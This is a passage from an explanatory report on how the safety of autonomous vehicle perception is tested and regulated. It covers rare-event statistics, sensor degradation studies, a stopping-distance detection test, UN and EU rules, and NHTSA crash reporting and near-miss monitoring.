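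The same arithmetic applies to miles on public roads. If a fleet drives 200 million miles without a particular kind of crash, its developer can claim a rate below about one per 67 million miles. A million miles without such a crash supports only a claim of less than one per 333,000 miles. Strictly, these limits hold for one version of the software on one mix of roads. After a major update or a move to a snowy city, the old miles are still relevant, but the developer can't simply add them to the new ones.

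### The heavy tail of rare events

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that driving has a "heavy tail", meaning a huge number of different events that are each very rare but together too common to ignore. More testing is therefore less effective than it would be if a few kinds of failure caused most of the risk. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which are the most important outcome but would probably never be seen by someone who studied a million tickets.

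How much risk engineers remove by fixing failures one by one depends on how many kinds of failure there are, as a made-up example shows. Two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 kilometres. The first fleet faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million kilometres. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per ten billion kilometres. After 100 million kilometres, each fleet has met about 1,000 surprises, and engineers then fix every kind they have seen. The first fleet has probably met all ten kinds many times, so the fixes remove all its risk from these surprises. The second has met about 995 of its 100,000 kinds, so the fixes remove about 1% of its risk.

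Many of these events contain nothing unusual. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop-sign pole. If the pole stands in the ground, the car should stop and then go. If a road worker is holding it, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Fixes may also fail, and Koopman cites a Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end networks make unwanted behavior harder to remove.

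The example with 100,000 kinds is too pessimistic if one fix covers many kinds at once. A detector that detects any solid object in the lane does not need separate fixes for ladders, boats and door panels. For road debris, this is the best reply to the heavy-tail argument and a good reason to invest in geometric detection. Geometric detection helps less with the road worker's sign, where the car has detected every object and the difficulty is in interpreting them together.

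Robotaxi companies also use remote staff to help cars with situations the software cannot resolve. Koopman considers these assistants essential to safety, but the car has to detect that it needs help, and networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. An assistant may then need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 300 metres in ten seconds. Remote help can therefore get a stopped car around debris but cannot prevent it from hitting debris it detected late.

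### Tests with degraded sensors

Most tests use new, clean sensors, but the average vehicle on US roads was 12.1 years old in 2021. NHTSA commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to study how long-term wear affects sensors. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) simulated scratches, tree sap, road tar, trapped spruce needles and bad bumper repairs, mostly at three levels of severity.

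Researchers first mounted two cameras, five radars and four lidars on a car and drove it around a target vehicle whose position they knew from precise GPS. Shellac in front of the one camera they analysed stopped it from reporting the target in nine trials, at all three shellac levels in three of the four manoeuvres. Some coatings instead reduced position errors, probably because they filtered out weak signals and left the strongest ones from the target. This could be a problem for debris detection, because a coating that improves a sensor's results on a car might completely hide a strip of tyre tread.

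The researchers then tested three production cars. Each car, with its camera clean and its radar covered, drove at 25 mph towards a stationary soft replica of a small car. Two of the cars warned the driver and braked in every test, but the third sometimes did neither.

| Material over the radar | Levels tested on the third car | Levels at which warning and braking failed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoxy | Low, medium, high | None |
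| Road tar (blacktop) | Low, medium, high | Medium, high |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | Low, medium | Low, medium |
| Body filler with mesh | Low, medium, high | High |
| Spruce needles | Low, medium, high | High |

A car that brakes only when its camera and radar agree would behave this way. Stowe and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest that the car's software may depend more on the strength of the radar reflection.

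Manufacturers had told the researchers that their cars switch off a driver-assistance system when a self-check finds degraded performance. To test this, the researchers covered the third car's radar with the heaviest steel-reinforced epoxy and repeated the approach. The car reported a fault after about 15 minutes. Until then, a driver could have been without automatic braking and had no way of knowing. Of the other two cars, one displayed system warnings during the tests even though its braking still worked, and the other never displayed any.

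The lane-marking tests needed a clean baseline because the car with the braking failures missed the dashed yellow line on its left about 60% of the time even with nothing over its camera. On another car, the heaviest layer of shellac caused fewer errors than the lighter ones, perhaps because it contained fewer air bubbles, so more dirt does not always mean worse detection. The researchers ran each lane-marking condition only once per car, and three cars cannot represent the whole market. The study is good evidence that a degraded radar can disable emergency braking without immediate notice, but it does not show how often this happens on the road.

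### A pass mark based on stopping distance

Researchers at NIST, the US standards and measurement institute, have proposed a test of whether a perception system detects an object early enough for the car to stop. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five standard detectors on the same images of a stop sign and averaged their confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. Passing requires the average to reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance and to stay at or above that level afterwards. The researchers also measured how much the detectors disagreed.

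The system can fail because of a single detector. If four detectors give 0.9 and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72, which is below the pass mark.

Vassilev and colleagues first used the CARLA simulator to test 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects blocking the sign. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather, graffiti and altered signs. The simulated car drove at 30 mph and had a stopping distance of 25.55 metres. The researchers also drove a real car twice with a person standing in front of the sign.

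| Scene | Average confidence at the stopping distance | Distance at which it finally stayed high |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Under 14 m |
| Simulated, rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 13 m |
| Simulated, clear day, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Simulated, fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
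| Real car, 10 mph (stopping distance 6 m) | Above 0.75 | About 7 m |
| Real car, 25 mph (stopping distance 19 m) | 0.00 | About 13 m |

Of the weather settings, fog and low sun had the largest effects. The slower real drive still failed the test because confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres before recovering. In the faster drive, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was too close to stop comfortably, so agreement between networks is poor evidence that the road is clear.

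The rule is a good model for debris tests because it measures whether detection comes in time and lasts, but it needs several changes first. It has no penalty for false alarms, so a detector that reported a stop sign everywhere would pass. It also scores each image without tracking, which might have helped a real system maintain detection through the brief drop at 10 metres. Finally, the researchers used the dry-road stopping distance in rain, although their own formula gives 50.7 metres on a wet road.

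The evidence covers only one kind of object. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the failures with case studies and give no overall pass rate. They note that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. Because they tested every combination, they could use only a few settings per factor. For future work, they recommend random sampling or a search guided by earlier failures.

### What standards and regulations require

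Two voluntary standards address perception errors. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working detector misses a white trailer. It requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk, and look for hazardous situations they do not yet know about. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Neither standard sets a distance at which a car must detect a given piece of debris.

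The United Nations has moved closest to common binding rules. Its vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will need a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, a system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant" to its driving. However, the draft set no quantitative performance requirements and did not require any particular technology, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

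Approval authorities will therefore have to judge whether a manufacturer's evidence on debris is good enough. Guidance on what evidence to expect was still a draft awaiting review in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The approval came in two legal forms. One is a global technical regulation, which each participating country decides how to adopt. The other is UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

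The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles on set routes, in set areas and in car parks. It requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios. Its definition of operational safety includes missed detections, fog and sunlight, and its critical scenarios include low sun glaring into cameras. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. On that definition alone, a car that prevented many ordinary crashes could qualify even if it hit more debris than human drivers do.

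In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 31 July 2026 the agency began collecting comments for an update to that guidance. NHTSA had already asked for comments on the UN draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which explains that a country can decline to adopt the rules if it gives its reasons in writing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has told the UN forum that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

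Driver assistance falls under separate UN rules. Under the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems assist only within defined limits and the driver remains responsible. A supervised car that fails to detect a door panel can therefore still be working within its approval.

### Monitoring after release

US crash reports are the main public source on failures after release, but they leave out most of the events that would reveal a weakness early. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Incident Reporting* (2026) sets out the current rules, which require companies to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For driver assistance, companies must report a crash only if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road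 user. For driverless cars, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed and many that cause only property damage.

A company must report a crash in which a driverless car hits a metal ramp and damages only its suspension, but not the same crash in a supervised car. The reports therefore cannot be used to directly compare how often each kind of car hits debris.

NHTSA's reporting rules do not cover near misses. The agency received 14 comments on the rules and has asked for another three years' approval to collect the data, according to the US Department of Transportation. Companies can still count near misses themselves. If a car needs 90 metres to stop and first detects a panel at 92 metres, it avoids a collision by two metres. Companies that log these margins can find a problem long before a crash reveals it. Koopman argues that because "getting lucky doesn't scale", companies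 should treat a potentially severe event as a safety problem even when nobody is hurt.

Silent misses, in which the car fails to detect an object but neither reacts nor crashes, are harder to find than errors that make it swerve or brake hard. For example, the car may drive past a panel in the next lane without ever detecting it. Engineers can search recordings for these misses with a larger, slower network, or start from frames in which an object was close and clear and check whether the car missed it in earlier ones. They should also have people review randomly chosen clips, since clips saved after a swerve or hard braking will contain few silent misses.

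Comparing two searches gives an estimate of how many objects both missed. Suppose a large network finds 80 pieces of debris in a set of recordings and human reviewers find 60, with 48 appearing on both lists. The reviewers found 60% of the network's objects, so their 60 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 100. Together the two searches found 92, so both missed about eight. This assumes that objects missed by one search are no more likely than others to be missed by the other. If low contrast hides the same debris from both, the number missed is higher.

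Under-reporting can also make safety appear to change when it hasn't. A company doesn't have to report a crash until it learns of it, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data have hidden some crashes in poor visibility. If a fleet has 100 reportable crashes a year, and better data collection raises the number the company learns of from 60 to 90, crashes will appear to have increased by 50%. Regulators therefore need to know how a company finds its crashes, as well as how many it reports.
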